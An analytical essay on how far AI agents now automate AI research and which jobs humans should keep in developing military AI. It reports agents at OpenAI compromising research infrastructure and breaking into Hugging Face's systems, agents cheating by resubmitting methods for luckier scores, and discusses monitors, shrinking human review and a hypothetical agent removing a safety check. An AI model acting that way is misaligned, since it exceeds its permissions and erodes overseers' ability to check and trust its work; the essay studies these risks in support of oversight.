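The case for involving soldiers and human-factors researchers assumes that people build military AI, which was a safe assumption when Schaefer, Perelman and colleagues made the argument in 2021. Since then, AI companies have handed much of their own research to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing the results of published papers, and fifteen months later it scored close to the maximum. Agents now also write code, run new experiments and propose training methods, so anyone who demands human involvement has to specify what the humans should do.

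Human involvement in research can mean doing any of at least four jobs. Suppose AI agents are developing the next version of the software that drives the example crew's left-hand vehicle. Someone has to choose the problem to work on, such as the vehicle's tendency to drive along skylines. Someone has to supply judgements and data, for example by rating routes. Someone has to check whether the new version works, and someone has to approve putting it in the vehicle. AI may be able to do some of these jobs but not others.

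### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an index of how far AI has automated its research and development. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and it collaborated on or led more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at that level would, by itself, identify a problem and develop, test and deploy a solution.

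The index is less precise than it looks. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude was rating its own contribution. A stepped scale can also exaggerate a trend. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 by August.

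Earlier that month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People also still step in often, with at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

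Hours and task shares measure activity, and staff are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR then worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and unreleased results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the newest figure, which came from this work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

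METR's estimate is better evidence than either company's own measure because it concerns progress, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic, which could censor the report, also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

### Choosing the problem

Most tests of AI agents' research ability give the agents a number to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them only a question. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each was the central question of its paper, and the papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' authors then graded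 the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering almost unaided, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

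Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But in a run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got a much more favourable result from the same model. (Two of the three are at Anthropic.) They set agents to train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and giving in to users' false beliefs. Five agents at a time searched the literature, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes per method and saw the scores, for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

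closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the rest. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

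Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods after each result and the best one came from about 150 attempts, whereas the researchers couldn't revise theirs. The agents also did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own, which is a more informative result.

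People set the direction of this experiment by choosing the ten faults, the tests and the rules before the agents started, so it showed only that the agents could do without advice about methods. In the experiment with unpublished papers, people also chose the question but left the agents to decide what would count as a good answer, and the agents decided badly. Neither experiment tested whether an AI could choose what was worth studying. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, since the company may not be asking them to.

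### Supplying judgements and data

AI now does much more of the work of producing training data. About three-quarters of the methods in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment used training material that the small model had produced itself, and the rules banned copying from a stronger model. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. By contrast, Llama 2-Chat, a language model from 2023, was trained using more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The contrast is exaggerated because the unfinished Claude had already had some of this kind of training and the audit covered only ten faults.

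People still supplied the standard, though. Once someone has defined a deceptive answer, software can label thousands of answers, but any mistake in the definition will carry over to the labels. For the left-hand vehicle, software could use lines of sight to label a million simulated routes as hidden or exposed. A soldier who has driven under observation might add that on a dry track, dust reveals a vehicle even behind a ridge. She would only have to point this out once, but nobody would know to ask her.

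### Checking results

The clearest evidence on what happens to human checking comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

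The whole company's output rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

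People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number no person reviewed rose ninefold. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of all changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-authored changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He, Agarwal and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But neither measure would capture faults that take a year to cause problems.

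Public AI projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the changes that did. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewing AI-generated code also takes time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

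It is unclear whether AI could do the checking instead. The agents that worked on the unpublished papers also asked AI reviewers for criticism and got many of the objections that the authors later raised, but they mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing course. Their own reviewer also never accepted a draft, and with only two papers, both bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it recognised bad work or just rejected everything.

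An AI checker may share the builder's blind spots. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. That count excludes any kind of cheating the model doesn't recognise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes ten serious mistakes. An AI reviewer misses three of them because it shares the misunderstanding that caused them, and it catches 80% of the other seven, so on average 4.4 get through. A second AI reviewer with the same misunderstanding would reduce that to about 3.3, while a person who doesn't share it would reduce it to 2.2 by catching only half of what remains. This is the best argument for human checkers, because it holds even if they are no better than the machine. But they have to read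 the changes, and the table suggests that they are doing so less often.

### Approving changes

AI can already perform the mechanical step of approving a change, and late in the study the software company began approving some changes automatically. Throughout the study, people approved about half of the company's pull requests without comment. If they didn't understand the changes, their approval probably caught much the same mistakes as automatic approval, and they were like the operators who accept a machine's advice without checking it.

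Human approval leaves someone accountable, because a named official, unlike a model, can explain a decision to an inquiry and lose a job over it. But no official can approve every action. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. People at Anthropic therefore approve the rules and look at the exceptions, much like a commander who sets a weapon's limits in advance.

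The remaining argument for keeping people central is that they need time to react when the rules fail. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure. It later restored the service with more restrictions. The same agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. People could still stop the work, but only after the break-in. If research speeds up and people take as long to notice problems as they do now, agents will get further before anyone stops them.

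### People as the bottleneck and the dispute over pace

All this checking takes a lot of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic staff study from October in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In some teams, reading everything the interactive agents produced could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the same study.

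The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relates this to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If human checking takes up 20% of a project, infinitely fast agents can make the project at most five times faster. A rival that halves its checking can make the project up to ten times faster. Competition therefore pushes companies to cut checking, the one part people still do, even if every company would prefer that they all kept it.

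Anthropic used this kind of reasoning in June to argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had taken a different approach in a report the day before, arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. A July letter called "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the same question. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

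Critics of the call to slow down also disagree with each other. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the responses to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators.

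Restricting one AI model may make that model safer without giving human checkers any more time. According to OpenAI's own records, the company tightened security for its Astra models in August, and the computing power that went to training experiments with them fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models' use of computing power rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A general slowdown would give checkers more time, but it would help only if the companies used that time for checking.

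### Which jobs need a soldier

Someone who has done the job in the field needs to choose the problem and the test, and this matters more when agents do the rest. The simulation in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial couldn't fully reproduce weather. A battle manager knows that an infrared-guided weapon is a bad choice under cloud, but agents that spent 48 hours improving planning software in a simulator without clouds would have no reason to learn this. They might remove a weather check that slowed the software down. Human programmers could make the same mistake, but more slowly, and they might talk to a battle manager first.

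Soldiers also have to supply judgements where no rule exists yet, such as how much delay to accept to keep a vehicle off a skyline. Once a model can imitate their standard, they don't need to supply thousands of ratings, but someone should compare the model's ratings with new ratings from soldiers whenever the enemy or the terrain changes.

Checking a new version involves reviewing its code and testing whether a tired crew can predict its behaviour. An engineer is better placed than an infantryman to review the code, and an AI reviewer may be better than both, but the second task requires a crew. It also gets harder as development speeds up. If military software improved at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month trial would span almost a year of progress at the old pace, and the soldiers might end up judging a version that nobody intended to field.

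The official who approves the change needs both the authority to refuse it and results from people who have served in such a crew, though she doesn't need to have served in one herself.

Armed forces appear to have published much more about AI that plans battles, such as COA-GPT and the DASH tools, than about AI that builds military AI. In its accounts of DASH, the Air Force doesn't report how much of the tools' code AI wrote or how much of it a person read. No armed force seems to publish a counterpart to Anthropic's index, though its suppliers' programmers probably use the same coding agents as other programmers. For each new version of a system, an army could require the supplier to state who chose the tests, what share of the changes a person reviewed, and whether soldiers had used that version or an earlier one.
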